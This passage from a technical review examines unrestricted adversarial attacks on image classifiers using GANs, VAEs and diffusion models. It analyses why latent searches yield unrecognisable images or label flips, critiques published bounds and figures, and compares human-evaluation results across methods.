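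Testing random directions tends to hide the uneven stretching, because a random direction mixes all the singular directions and its effect is close to an average. Wang and Ponce calculated that, for n latent numbers, the variance of the squared stretch across random directions is 2/(n + 2) times its variance across singular directions, or 1/65 for n = 128. Someone who checks a latent ball by adding random noise will usually see moderate changes and could miss the few directions in which the same ball contains quite different images.

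Two latent vectors can also be far apart and still produce almost the same image. Wen and colleagues took images from PGAN and searched for other latent vectors that would reproduce them. The copies were nearly identical to the originals, but their latent vectors were 25 apart on average. For comparison, two unrelated PGAN latent vectors, which have 512 entries each, are typically only 32 apart. Moving the same distance in random directions gave completely different faces.

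Some changes are too abrupt for a single stretching factor to describe. *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models* (2025) reports boundaries in latent space where the stretch grows without limit. The bound that Tanielian and colleagues proved requires the stretch to have a finite limit, L. The bridge in that bound gets thinner as L grows, so a generator with very sharp boundaries might produce fewer in-between images. But a tiny latent ball that crossed such a boundary would contain two different kinds of image, so label flips could become more of a problem than unrecognisable images. *Geometric Decoupling* (2026) extends Jacobian measurements to latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, and describes their geometry under unusual inputs as an open question.

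One response is to measure a latent step by its effect on the image. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary latent gradient descent often leaves the manifold because it ignores how unevenly the generator stretches space. The paper defines the data manifold as the generator's range, but its argument makes sense only if "manifold" means the set of realistic images.

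To measure a step, they replace its ordinary squared length with

$$v^{\top} J^{\top} G_R\, J\, v,$$

where $G_R$ measures how much a change in the image affects the internal features of networks trained to resist adversarial examples. They chose these features because distances between raw pixels match human perception poorly, and an ordinary classifier's features are themselves easy to fool. The method starts with a path from the original image to a real example of the target class, then adjusts the path so that the features change as little as possible along it. It outperformed earlier latent searches on three image datasets. However, its purpose is to show what would have to change for the image to belong in the target class. An attacker who wants people to keep seeing the source class would count such an image as a label flip.

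### Finding more realistic parts of latent space

To find a direction that improves an image, Wen and colleagues drew a line from its original vector to a distant vector that gives a nearly identical image, then continued in the same direction around the shell. The images became more realistic until they resembled an average face, which the researchers call a protoimage. Beyond the protoimage, the person's identity changed and the quality fell again.

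The measured gains were small. On CelebA, the method lowered PGAN's Fréchet Inception Distance from 12.09 to 11.69. This distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Drawing latent vectors closer to the origin, a common alternative, gave 11.84. For a simpler Wasserstein GAN, the method lowered the distance from 58.53 to 57.38.

The CelebA protoimages were all female, which the researchers attribute to the larger number of women in the dataset. They found that most of a face's attributes survived until the walk reached the protoimage, but a male face that moved all the way there would become female. A more realistic image can therefore be less useful to an attacker whose source class is male.

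*Latent Constraints* (Engel, Hoffman and Roberts, 2017) trained a separate network to recognise good regions of a VAE's latent space. Random draws from the prior can fall into "holes" between the codes of real images, where the VAE has not been trained. The separate network learned to distinguish those codes from random draws, which were then moved until the network classified them as codes of real images. The resulting faces were more realistic and stayed sharp. A standard GAN does not have holes of this kind, because it trains on random draws and does not assign codes to real images. Using the same approach on a GAN would require another source of examples of good and bad latent vectors.

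## Why does the search pick out the generator's bad images?

The attack keeps an image when the attacked classifier f outputs a label different from the one requested from the generator. An error in either network can cause this mismatch. If the attacker requests a 5 and the generator produces a clear 8, an accurate classifier outputs 8, and an untargeted attack keeps the image as a success. Bad images can therefore make up a large share of the kept images even if they are rare in the generator's range.

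### The selection effect

Suppose an attacker draws 100,000 random samples from a generator, and 2% of them don't show the requested class. The classifier's label differs from the requested label for 95% of these 2,000 bad samples, or 1,900 images. It also differs for 0.5% of the 98,000 good samples, or 490 images. About 80% of the mismatches therefore come from the generator's errors, even though only 2% of its samples are bad.

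In general, let b be the share of samples that are bad, a the rate at which f disagrees with the label on bad samples, and e its error rate on good ones. The generator's share of the disagreements is

$$\frac{ab}{ab + e(1-b)}.$$

A better classifier makes bad images a larger share of the misclassified samples. With the same generator, this share is 28% if the classifier f mislabels 5% of good samples and 95% if f mislabels 0.1%.

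In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) drew MNIST digits from an ordinary class-conditional GAN, without any search, and kept those that Kolter and Wong's certified classifier got wrong. Crowdworkers saw the intended digit in 66% of these images. When the researchers grouped the images by intended digit and wrong label, the average across groups was 58%. This average may be lower because it gives rare confusions as much weight as common ones. If the classifier hardly ever mistakes a good 2 for a 6, most of the "2s" that it labels 6 will be the generator's errors.

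A generator that rarely fails could still produce these figures. The certified classifier labels 98.2% of real test digits correctly. If it is equally accurate on good generated digits, disagrees with the requested label on 95% of bad ones, and the generator fails 1% of the time, bad images would make up about 35% of the disagreements. That is close to the 34% of images in which workers did not see the intended digit. If generated digits are harder to classify than real ones, the generator must have failed more than 1% of the time to produce that share.

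A latent search changes the proportions because it turns images that f labels correctly into images that f mislabels. Suppose we run 100,000 searches with the same imaginary generator, and 95% of the 2,000 bad starting points again lead to kept images, all of them bad. Suppose also that 30% of the searches from the 98,000 good starting points end with an image that fools f and still shows the source class, 5% end with an image that no longer shows it, and the rest fail. The attack then keeps 29,400 good images and 6,800 bad ones, so 81% of the kept images are valid. This is near the rates that Song and colleagues reported, and well above the 66% from sampling alone.

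The result depends heavily on how easily f can be fooled. If only 3% of searches from good starting points produce a valid adversarial image, and the other numbers stay the same, the attack keeps 2,940 good images and the same 6,800 bad ones, so only 30% of the images it keeps are valid. Restarting after each failure doesn't help, because it gives the attack another chance to land on a bad starting point.

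The main term of the loss, $\mathcal{L}_0$, does not distinguish good images from bad ones. Suppose the attacker requests a 5 and wants f to output 3. A clear 5 that f classifies as a 3 with 60% confidence has a loss of 0.51, while a clear 3 that f correctly classifies with 99% confidence has a loss of 0.01. If a downhill path connects the two, gradient descent will follow it from the valid adversarial image to the clear 3, which is a label flip.

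### The case for a sturdy generator

The argument so far depends on how often a search makes the classifier f err compared with how often it spoils the image. Song and colleagues argued that f is more likely to fail than the generator. On MNIST, their generator expands 128 latent entries into 784 pixels, while the classifier reduces 784 pixels to ten scores. They offered a proposition about random linear maps to show that this difference in shape makes the generator more robust than the classifier.

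Let W be a matrix that turns m inputs into n outputs. Assume that its entries are independent random numbers, none larger than K in size. If each input changes by at most ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ, Proposition 1 bounds the average change in an output:

$$\frac{1}{n}\max_{\|\Delta x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\|W\Delta x\|_1 \;\le\; \epsilon K m\left(1 + 4\sqrt{\frac{\log 2 + \frac{1}{m}\log\frac{1}{\delta}}{n}}\right).$$

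The right-hand side grows with the number of inputs and shrinks with the number of outputs. With ε = 0.1, K = 1 and δ = 0.05, it is about 14 for a matrix of the generator's shape and 161 for one of the classifier's shape. Song and colleagues concluded that when a small latent move changes f's output, the error is probably in f rather than in the generator.

The proposition does not support this conclusion, because a simpler bound is always tighter. Each output changes by a sum of m products, each at most εK in size, so no output can change by more than εKm. The published bound is εKm multiplied by a number greater than 1. The simpler bound holds for every matrix whose entries are at most K in size, without any assumptions about independence or probability. The number of outputs appears only in the multiplier, which makes the published bound looser.

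The intuition does hold for some random matrices. Assume also that each entry has mean zero, so that positive and negative contributions tend to cancel. A standard argument (McDiarmid's inequality for each corner of the ball, then a union bound over all $2^m$ corners) gives

$$\epsilon K\left(\sqrt{m} + \sqrt{\frac{2m\left(m\log 2 + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)}{n}}\right).$$

With the same numbers as before, this is about 1.7 for the generator's shape and 32 for the classifier's. More outputs now lower the value, because one change to the inputs cannot line up with hundreds of independent rows at once.

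Trained generators differ greatly from such matrices. Song and colleagues apply their result to a non-linear network by treating it as linear near each input, with its Jacobian as W. They call this extension "not rigorously proven". It requires the Jacobian's entries to be independent, but a latent number that slants a digit changes many neighbouring pixels together. A 784-by-128 matrix of independent, zero-mean entries with equal variance would stretch some directions at most about 2.4 times as much as others. For the MNIST GANs that Odena, Buckman and colleagues measured, that factor was in the hundreds or thousands, if the logarithms they reported were natural.

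The comparison between the two networks also has problems. An upper bound only limits how far a network's output can move, so the output of the network with the higher bound may not move further in practice. K may also differ between the generator and the classifier, and ε measures a change in latent numbers for the generator but in pixel brightness for the classifier. In the actual attack, the classifier f receives whatever change the generator produces, not a separate change of size ε.

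Average pixel change is also a poor measure of whether an image's class has changed. Adding a bar of ten black pixels can turn a 1 into a 7, yet it changes the average pixel by only 0.013. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 changes the average nearly eight times as much and leaves the digit easy to read. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) studies small pixel changes that alter the label people give an image but not the classifier's answer. On MNIST, some classifiers that appeared robust had high error rates when judged against people's labels for the altered images.

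Workers recognised nearly all of the 8s but only about half of the 1s. The argument from dimensions cannot explain that gap, because the generator and the classifier have the same numbers of inputs and outputs whichever digit the attacker requests. The argument also concerns only what happens when z moves, so it does not cover images that were already wrong at the starting point.

Song and colleagues presented the analysis as one possible explanation that rests on strong assumptions. Their human study supports the claim that f was usually the network at fault better than the proposition does, at least for their generators and datasets.

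### Conflict between realism and deception

Dunn and colleagues ran a more direct test of whether fooling a classifier works against realism. Their attack changes the generator's weights instead of searching its inputs, so they could train a GAN with two losses at once: the usual one for realistic images and another for images that fool f. At each training step they computed the gradient of each loss and took the cosine of the angle between them:

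$$\cos\theta = \frac{\nabla \ell_{\text{real}} \cdot \nabla \ell_{\text{attack}}}{\|\nabla \ell_{\text{real}}\|\;\|\nabla \ell_{\text{attack}}\|}.$$

When the cosine between the two losses' gradients is 1, the same small step improves both losses fastest. At 0, a small step that improves one loss fastest has almost no effect on the other, and at −1, a small step that improves one makes the other worse. If both gradients have length 1, their sum has length $\sqrt{2 + 2\cos\theta}$, which is 1.41 when the cosine is 0 and 0.45 when it is −0.9. At −1 the gradients cancel and training stops making progress.

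When Dunn and colleagues trained a generator from scratch on both realism and the attack loss, the cosine between the two gradients tended towards −1. They noted that the cosine between random directions in a space with so many weights would rarely be more than 0.001 from zero. When they first trained the generator on realism alone and added the attack loss afterwards, the gradients conflicted much less.

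According to the paper, realistic images occupy a thin region of pixel space, while almost every point in pixel space is close to an image that fools a classifier. An untrained generator outputs noise, and the nearest images that fool f are also noise. A pretrained generator starts among realistic images, some of which have realistic adversarial images nearby. Pretraining only partly solved the problem. Without further precautions, the share of images that fooled f rose quickly to almost 100%, but the images became noticeably unrealistic.

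These gradients are for the generator's weights, which a latent search does not change. Updating the weights can change the whole range of images the generator can produce, whereas a latent search only selects images from the existing range. The latent attack also starts with a trained generator, so the milder conflict after pretraining is the closer comparison.

The same conflict could still arise in latent space. Measuring it would require the gradients of f's loss and of some realism score with respect to z. The baseline would also differ, because two unrelated gradients with only 128 entries typically have a cosine of about ±0.09. Song and colleagues' loss contains no realism score, not even their GAN discriminator's. If a step towards fooling f makes the image less realistic, only the distance penalty and, on SVHN and CelebA, the auxiliary classifier might oppose it.

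### Why the auxiliary classifier is a weak guard

The auxiliary classifier c is meant to keep the image in the source class. It should reject images that no longer show that class and accept good images that fool f, but there are reasons to doubt that it does either reliably.

The bad images that remain after training are probably ones that c misses. Training rewards the generator for images that c assigns to the requested class, which removes many of the errors c can detect. The attack then adjusts z to raise c's confidence further, which may move z towards images with the errors that remain.

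Good images can also fail the check if c makes the same mistakes as f. Khoshpasand Foumani (2020), in *On the Evaluation of Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Networks*, tested this with his own AC-GAN, whose auxiliary classifier labelled only 84.6% of ordinary MNIST test digits correctly. He then altered digits to fool two other networks, without using the auxiliary classifier. The auxiliary classifier's accuracy fell to 30.5% on the digits made to fool one network and 21.8% on those made to fool the other.

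He also measured how far an image has to move in the direction of the attack before each network's classification changes. The distances were similar for the auxiliary classifier and the other networks, which suggests that their boundaries between classes are similar too. This is evidence against Song and colleagues' hypothesis that f and c are "relatively uncorrelated", though it comes from different networks from theirs. The pixel changes were also large, equivalent to about 0.18 per pixel if spread evenly. Latent changes might carry over to the auxiliary classifier less often.

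A guard that makes the same mistakes as f could be worse than no guard. The table shows how four hypothetical guards would handle the 1,900 bad and 490 good disagreements from the sampling example.

| Guard | Bad images kept | Good images kept | Generator's share of kept images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,900 | 490 | 80% |
| Accepts 10% of bad and 95% of good | 190 | 466 | 29% |
| Accepts 90% of bad and 95% of good | 1,710 | 466 | 79% |
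| Accepts 90% of bad and 30% of good | 1,710 | 147 | 92% |

A guard that accepts most bad images barely helps. If it also rejects most of the good images that fool f, it removes the images the attacker wants and raises the share of bad images among those it accepts.

There is little direct evidence on how much the auxiliary classifier c helps in practice. Khoshpasand Foumani built a similar latent attack without one, training a separate GAN for each class. Three people labelled the results. For the Mądry network on MNIST, 85.7% of the images were human-confirmed successes, almost the same as the 85.2% that Song and colleagues reported. But Song and colleagues had given c no weight in their MNIST searches, so this comparison does not show whether c helps.

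They did use c on SVHN, where workers recognised the source class in 84.2% of their images without pixel noise, compared with about 72% of Khoshpasand Foumani's. We would expect this difference if the guard helps, but he attributed his lower rate partly to each of his GANs having only one class of house numbers to learn from. The attacks and the people labelling the images also differed. A proper test would run the same search on the same generator with and without c.

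### Robust classifiers and changes that people can see

Making a classifier robust could make label flips more likely. When an attacker changes pixels to raise an ordinary classifier's confidence in another class, the result usually looks like a grainy version of the original. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reported that with an adversarially trained classifier, the altered images showed prominent features of the wrong class, and people could often take them for real examples of it. Researchers say such a classifier has perceptually aligned gradients, meaning that the pixel changes that most affect its output are also meaningful to people.

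Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found that perceptually aligned gradients occur with randomized smoothing as well as adversarial training. Randomized smoothing makes a classifier robust by combining its answers on many noisy copies of an image. Conversely, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers to have aligned gradients and found that this made them more robust.

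Some image-generation methods, such as the one in *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), steer a generator towards a chosen class with gradients from an adversarially trained classifier, because these gradients are expected to add convincing features of that class. Such features are a problem for an attacker who wants people to keep seeing the source class.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested how strongly these changes affect people. They altered photographs using either an ordinary network or an adversarially trained (robust) one, with the same limit on the total change to the pixels. Online participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine kinds of animal. Changes from the ordinary network had little effect on their answers. With the largest changes from a robust network, about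 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong animal, participants chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Showing the images for longer, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference to how often the changes disrupted people's answers. The largest changes were ten times the limit used to train the network, so the experiment does not show that every successful attack on a robust classifier is visible.

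Smaller changes can also alter what people see. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked a very robust CIFAR-10 classifier, changing each pixel by at most 8/255. The attack fooled it on 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and OpenAI's GPT-4 then labelled those images. By the team's criteria, 727 of them, or 28%, no longer clearly showed their original class. In 39% of the 727, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the classifier, and the rest were ambiguous.

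Here the selection effect occurs without a generator. The attack failed on most images, so the ones that fooled the classifier included many that no longer fitted their original label. The team was small and knew the purpose of the study, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Some photographs were also hard to label before the attack.

In a latent attack, the gradient from f passes through the generator, which filters out pixel changes it cannot produce. If a robust classifier's gradient points towards visible features of the target class, the generator may be able to produce many of them, so more of the gradient gets through. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) attributes this alignment to the gradients lying close to the image manifold. If that is right, attacking a robust classifier should produce fewer unrecognisable images and more label flips. The filtering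 might also reduce the difference between robust and non-robust classifiers, because attacks on either can only use changes the generator can produce.

Dunn and colleagues made the closest comparison with a GAN, adjusting generators' weights to fool each classifier. People saw the intended digit in 90% of the images that fooled an ordinary classifier and 80% of those that fooled the certified one. This fits the idea that robust classifiers lead to more changes of class, but it also fits a simpler explanation. A robust classifier is harder to fool, so fewer good images fool it and the generator's mistakes make up a larger share of the images that do. Dunn and colleagues did not report what people saw when they didn't see the intended digit, so it is unclear whether the extra failures were clear pictures of the wrong digit, as aligned gradients would predict, or pictures of no digit at all.

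## How can the images be kept recognisable?

An attacker who wants more recognisable images can retrain the generator, search a different part of it, or replace the GAN with a diffusion model. People labelled about 99% of the images correctly in an attack on StyleGAN, the highest recognition rate, though the task made label flips unlikely. Several other methods mainly made the attack faster, or improved image-quality scores without anyone checking what the images showed.

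### Retraining the generator

Song and colleagues leave the generator unchanged, while Dunn and colleagues fine-tune it until many of its images fool a particular classifier f. The attacker can then generate an image from each random latent vector in a single pass and keep the ones that fool f, without having to search.

Fine-tuning combines two losses. The first, $\ell_{\text{real}}$, is the generator's ordinary GAN loss, which is low when the images look real. The second rewards the generator for fooling f. In a targeted attack it is

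$$\ell_{\text{attack}} = \max_{c \ne y_t} f_c(x) - f_{y_t}(x),$$

where $f_c(x)$ is f's score for class c. This loss is negative once the target class has the highest score.

Minimising the sum of the two losses works badly. Their gradients often conflict, and the sum keeps rewarding the generator for making a misclassified image even more strongly misclassified. Dunn and colleagues therefore multiply the losses, after first passing each one through a function s:

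$$\ell = s(\ell_{\text{real}}) \cdot s(\ell_{\text{attack}}), \qquad s(\ell) = \begin{cases} 1 + e^{\ell} & \text{if } \ell \le 0 \\ 2 + \ell & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

(The full version has a confidence margin, which is set to zero here.) For positive losses, s has a slope of 1, so if the target class trails the leading class by 2 points, closing the gap lowers s by 2. For negative losses, the slope shrinks quickly. If the target class leads by 5 points, the slope is 0.007 and s is almost exactly 1. The product is then nearly equal to $s(\ell_{\text{real}})$, and the generator can reduce it mainly by making the image more realistic.

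Multiplying the losses gives the attack gradient more weight as the images get less realistic, because that weight includes the factor $s(\ell_{\text{real}})$. For example, if the target class trails by 2 points and $\ell_{\text{real}}$ rises from 1 to 6, the weight on the attack gradient rises from 3 to 8, while the weight on the realism gradient stays at 4. This drawback may be one reason the attack loss still came to dominate training.

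Dunn and colleagues addressed that problem by adding an "attack rate", μ. At each training step they use the combined loss with probability μ and the ordinary GAN loss otherwise. They set μ to 0.1, so about nine steps in ten train the generator on realism alone. With a higher rate, more of the images fool f, but the images are less realistic.

With fine-tuning, people saw the intended digit in 80% of the MNIST images that fooled Kolter and Wong's certified classifier, for both untargeted and targeted attacks. Without fine-tuning, the figures were 66% for untargeted attacks and 58% for targeted ones.

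The fine-tuned images were no more realistic, however. In another test, workers had to pick out the one generated image among ten. They missed fine-tuned images about 50% of the time, compared with 53% for images from the original GAN that also fooled the classifier. They would have missed perfectly realistic images 90% of the time. The selection effect is the most likely explanation for the higher recognition rate. Fine-tuning greatly increases the number of good images that fool f, so the generator's own mistakes make up a smaller share of all the images that fool it.

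Fine-tuning did not clearly beat the latent search at keeping digits recognisable. It scored 80%, while Song and colleagues' latent search had scored 88.8% against the same classifier. However, the 88.8% came from a majority vote of five workers, which usually raises such a rate, while the 80% appears to count single answers. In side-by-side comparisons with real digits, workers picked out the fine-tuned one 76% of the time, almost the same as the 78.2% for the latent search.

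The clear gain was speed. Dunn and colleagues estimate that their method, once trained, is 400 to 2,000 times as efficient as a latent search, which needs 100 to 500 iterations through both networks for each attempt. Training took 45,000 iterations for the untargeted MNIST attack, and an attacker has to repeat it for every new classifier.

Dunn and colleagues also fine-tuned BigGAN to attack an ImageNet classifier. In the untargeted case, more than 99% of its images fooled the classifier within 40 training steps. In the targeted case, it typically took about 100 steps for more than 10% of the images to receive the target label. Over that time the Inception Score, a common measure of image quality, typically fell from 70 to 12. They speculated that longer fine-tuning would restore some of the lost realism. They did not have people label the ImageNet images.

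The Inception Score depends on the labels that another classifier, an Inception network, gives to the generated images. It is high when the network is confident about each image and the labels vary across images. If a generator draws 1,000 classes equally often and the network labels every image correctly with full confidence, the score is 1,000. If an attack fools the network into calling a tenth of those images "tabby cat", the score drops to about 690, even if the images look just as good to people. The drop from 70 to 12 is much steeper, and the attack targeted a different network, so the images probably did get much worse.

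### Keeping the new generator close to the old one

Wang and colleagues also retrain a copy of the generator in their attack, AT-GAN, but they use a different loss to keep the images realistic. They penalise the copy for drawing an image that differs from what the original generator draws for the same latent vector and label. Leaving out a small random noise term, the loss is

$$\alpha\,\ell_{\text{target}} + \beta\,\lVert g_{\text{new}}(z, y) - g_{\text{old}}(z, y)\rVert,$$

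where $\ell_{\text{target}}$ is low when f outputs the target class, and α and β are weights.

If the original generator produces a clear 5 and AT-GAN's new image is almost identical, people should still see a 5. Dunn and colleagues' loss doesn't protect individual images this way, because it lets the generator produce a completely different 5 from the same latent vector. But if the original image was a malformed 5, AT-GAN's penalty also discourages the new generator from correcting it.

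Dunn and colleagues object that the penalty prevents AT-GAN from making truly unrestricted images, since each one has to resemble an existing output. The penalty also doesn't guarantee that an image is close to any real picture. AT-GAN is in effect a pixel attack on generated images, using a network trained in advance to make the changes.

Wang and colleagues tested AT-GAN on 16 MNIST classifiers (four designs, each trained in four ways). Between 90.0% and 99.9% of its images fooled the classifiers, compared with 43.6% to 87.8% for the latent search. They published sample images but reported no human labelling, so these figures don't measure how many images kept their class.

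They also offer a proof that the attack's images can be as realistic as real data. It shows that as the allowed distance between the two generators shrinks, the distribution of the new generator's images approaches that of the old one's. But at that limit the new generator produces the same images as the old one, and f labels most of those correctly, so the proof does not show that the images can be realistic and fool f at the same time.

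### Searching StyleGAN's style and noise

An attacker can also keep the generator fixed and search over variables other than its latent vector. The StyleGAN attack described earlier does this by changing style or noise variables. In *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) asked people to label the images this attack produced.

Three workers chose a label for each of 2,400 noise-based and 2,400 style-based images from LSUN, covering ten types of scene plus cars and cats. The majority label was right for 99.7% of the noise-based images and 98.7% of the style-based ones. The few failures among the style-based images included both unrecognisable images and wrong labels.

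A second test measured how much the attack reduced realism. Workers judged whether images were real or generated, with unaltered StyleGAN images included as a baseline. They called 74.7% of the unaltered images real, compared with 74.3% of the noise-based adversarial images and 70.8% of the style-based ones. Most of the doubt about the adversarial images therefore came from StyleGAN itself. Song and colleagues did not include this kind of baseline.

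The images were probably easier to recognise because StyleGAN makes better pictures than earlier GANs and the search is short. Untargeted attacks on LSUN took an average of 3.7 steps with noise and 6.8 with style. The untargeted attack also steers towards the class to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability, which will usually look very different from the image. That should make the attack less likely to change the image's true class by accident than steering towards the most similar wrong class would.

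The design of the generator may matter even more. StyleGAN takes no class label as input, and the paper's description of a model trained on bedrooms suggests that each category had its own generator. A generator trained only on bedrooms can hardly produce a church, whatever latent values it receives. The attacker gets this protection by training a separate generator for every source class, which is practical for 12 categories but much less so for 1,000.

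The worker study did not include faces, where label flips are a greater risk. Poursaeed and colleagues noticed that some attacks on a male–female classifier made women's faces more masculine or removed men's beards. Such changes may fool the classifier because they alter what people see, so we can't infer much about faces from the 99% result on LSUN.

### Changing values inside the generator

*Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, by Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), goes further into the network. A generator is a sequence of layers, each of which passes a set of numbers, called activations, to the next. The attack adds a change to the activations at several layers:

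$$g_i'(a_{i-1}) = g_i(a_{i-1}) + p_i \odot \sigma_i.$$

Here $g_i$ is the i-th layer, $a_{i-1}$ is its input, and $p_i$ is the change the attacker chooses. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each entry of $p_i$ by the matching entry of $\sigma_i$, the standard deviation of that activation in normal use. A change of 1 is therefore about equally unusual for every activation, even if some normally vary ten times as much as others.

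Changes to early layers affect large features such as an object's shape, while changes to later layers affect texture and edges. In one example, the attack made a classifier label a volcano as a goldfish by darkening the sky, adding an eruption of lava and slightly altering the texture of the trees and rocks. People can still recognise the volcano, even though the picture has changed a lot.

The attack tries to find a small change by limiting the change's total length. The limit starts at 1 and grows by 3% plus 0.1 after every step, so it reaches 4.2 after about 19 steps and 36 after about 75. These were the average sizes needed to fool an ordinary ImageNet classifier and an adversarially trained one, respectively. A faster-growing limit would shorten the search but usually lead to a larger change.

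Because even a small change might alter the class, five people judged the images. They first saw the unaltered image and chose one of four descriptions:

- it shows the requested class
- it shows something else
- it is unclear what it shows
- it does not show anything meaningful

If most judges did not choose the requested class, the researchers discarded the image. Otherwise, the judges who had chosen that class saw the altered version and picked from the same four descriptions. If most of them no longer chose the requested class, the researchers counted the attack as a failure, even though it had fooled the classifier.

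The first vote removed many flawed images that BigGAN had generated. For each classifier and type of change, judges saw an average of about 192 unaltered images and rejected about 53 (28%). Without this check, the researchers might have blamed the attack for images that were already flawed. When the attack could change every layer, it succeeded on more than 80% of the remaining images for each of the four classifiers.

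This test was easier for the judges than the one Song and colleagues used, because the unaltered image stayed on screen next to the altered one and the question named the requested class. Someone who sees only the altered image might not recognise it. The four answers could have separated label flips from unrecognisable images, but the published results combine them.

When Riccio and Tonella tested this method independently, it preserved the class of every pizza image but of only about half the valid digit images. Changing a generator's inner activations may therefore work well for BigGAN's photographs but not reliably preserve the class of simple digits.

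### Limiting the latent vector and choosing a generator

Maryam and colleagues clamp each entry of the latent vector to the range seen during training. They call this essential for keeping images valid, citing preliminary experiments without giving figures. Even with the clamp, the vector as a whole can still leave the shell where typical latent vectors lie.

Their comparison of generators gives more evidence. The table adds results for the VAE and the diffusion model to the earlier GAN results. For searches that began with the larger step size, it shows how many of the images that fooled the classifier were confirmed by people as successes.

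| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| SVHN | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

The diffusion model gave the most confirmed successes on all three tasks with photographs, and the fewest on both digit tasks. (The paper's text says that it preserved up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN on CIFAR-10. By the paper's own table, the ratio is about 7, and 32 is the difference between 37 and 5.)

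The VAE's ImageNet totals understate how well it preserved the source class. It makes blurry pictures, so the classifier correctly labelled only 14 of its 100 starting images of teddy bears and 25 of its pizzas. Of the images that then fooled the classifier, 64% of the teddy bears and 60% of the pizzas still showed the source class, compared with 27% and 44% for the GAN. The VAE may have preserved the class better because its searches started from encoded versions of real photographs, while the GAN's started from random vectors, but there are too few images to be sure.

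For house numbers, a smaller first step raised the diffusion model's confirmed successes from 4 of 95 to 15 of 66. The smaller step had not helped the GAN on the same data, so the best step size may depend on the generator.

The guidance scale may have put the diffusion model at a disadvantage. This setting controls how closely the model follows a text prompt naming the class to draw. Maryam and colleagues used a scale of 3.5 for the starting images but only 1.4 during the search. They say this helps preserve the label, but they also explain that higher values make images follow the prompt more closely. By that explanation, the prompt had less influence on the image just when the search was pushing it away from its class. A higher scale during the search might have prevented some label flips.

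The diffusion model is also slow. It took 1 to 2 seconds to make an image, compared with 0.7 to 21 milliseconds for the GANs. Speed matters because a search with 25 latent vectors needs up to 25 new images in every round.

### Guiding a diffusion model as it draws

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To generate a new image, it starts with pure noise, $x_T$, and removes a little at each of T steps to produce the finished image, $x_0$. An attacker can therefore influence the image at many of these steps, instead of making one change to the input.

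Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, use this to spread the attack over the denoising steps. At each step, the model first produces a slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$ of the source class. The attack then changes it to

$$x_{t-1}^{\text{new}} = x_{t-1} + s\,\sigma_t^2\,h.$$

Here h is the gradient, with respect to $x_{t-1}$, of the logarithm of f's confidence in the target class, $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the random noise the model uses at this step, and s sets the strength of the attack. The next denoising step can repair some of the damage, because the model still moves the image towards a realistic image of the source class.

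The rule comes from Bayes' theorem. Without an attack, the model draws $x_{t-1}$ from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance $\sigma_t^2$. To favour images that f assigns to the target class, we multiply the probability of each possible image by f's confidence in that class. Suppose the logarithm of this confidence is approximately linear near μ, with gradient h. The logarithm of the new probability is then, apart from a constant,

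$$-\frac{\lVert x - \mu \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + h \cdot (x - \mu) = -\frac{\lVert x - \mu - \sigma_t^2 h \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}.$$

This is another normal distribution with the same variance and its mean shifted by $\sigma_t^2 h$, which gives the update rule with s = 1. Dai and colleagues used s = 0.5 for MNIST and 0.7 for ImageNet. Much larger values produced noisy textures. The guidance has little effect in the early steps, because f cannot classify an image that is still mostly noise.

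The second part of AdvDiff resembles an ordinary latent attack. After generating a complete image, it uses the classifier's gradient to adjust the starting noise $x_T$, then generates another. Dai and colleagues found that repeating this more times fooled the classifier more often but lowered image quality, because it disturbed the distribution of the starting noise.

Dai and colleagues give a similar explanation for the failures of GAN attacks. They argue that a GAN's generator handles latent vectors adjusted by an attacker badly because it was trained on random ones. This could explain failures after a long search, but not failures close to the starting point, because a small move from a typical latent vector usually leads to another typical one. GANs also produce bad images from ordinary random vectors. Dai and colleagues' other explanation, that GANs are extremely sensitive to small latent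 changes, fits better with the uneven stretching that Wang and Ponce measured.

They compared the attacks on ImageNet using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), for which lower is better, the Inception Score, and precision, which estimates the share of images that look like real ones. Each cell gives the value without the attack, then the value with it.

| Generator and attack | FID | Inception Score | Precision |
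|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN, latent search | 19.3 → 25.4 | 250.3 → 129.4 | 0.95 → 0.81 |
| Diffusion model, AdvDiff | 12.3 → 16.2 | 385.5 → 343.8 | 0.94 → 0.90 |
| Diffusion model, untargeted AdvDiff | 12.3 → 22.8 | 385.5 → 220.8 | 0.94 → 0.85 |
| Diffusion model, DiffAttack | 12.3 → 20.5 | 385.5 → 264.3 | 0.94 → 0.83 |
| Diffusion model, AdvDiffuser | 12.3 → 26.8 | 385.5 → 206.8 | 0.94 → 0.70 |

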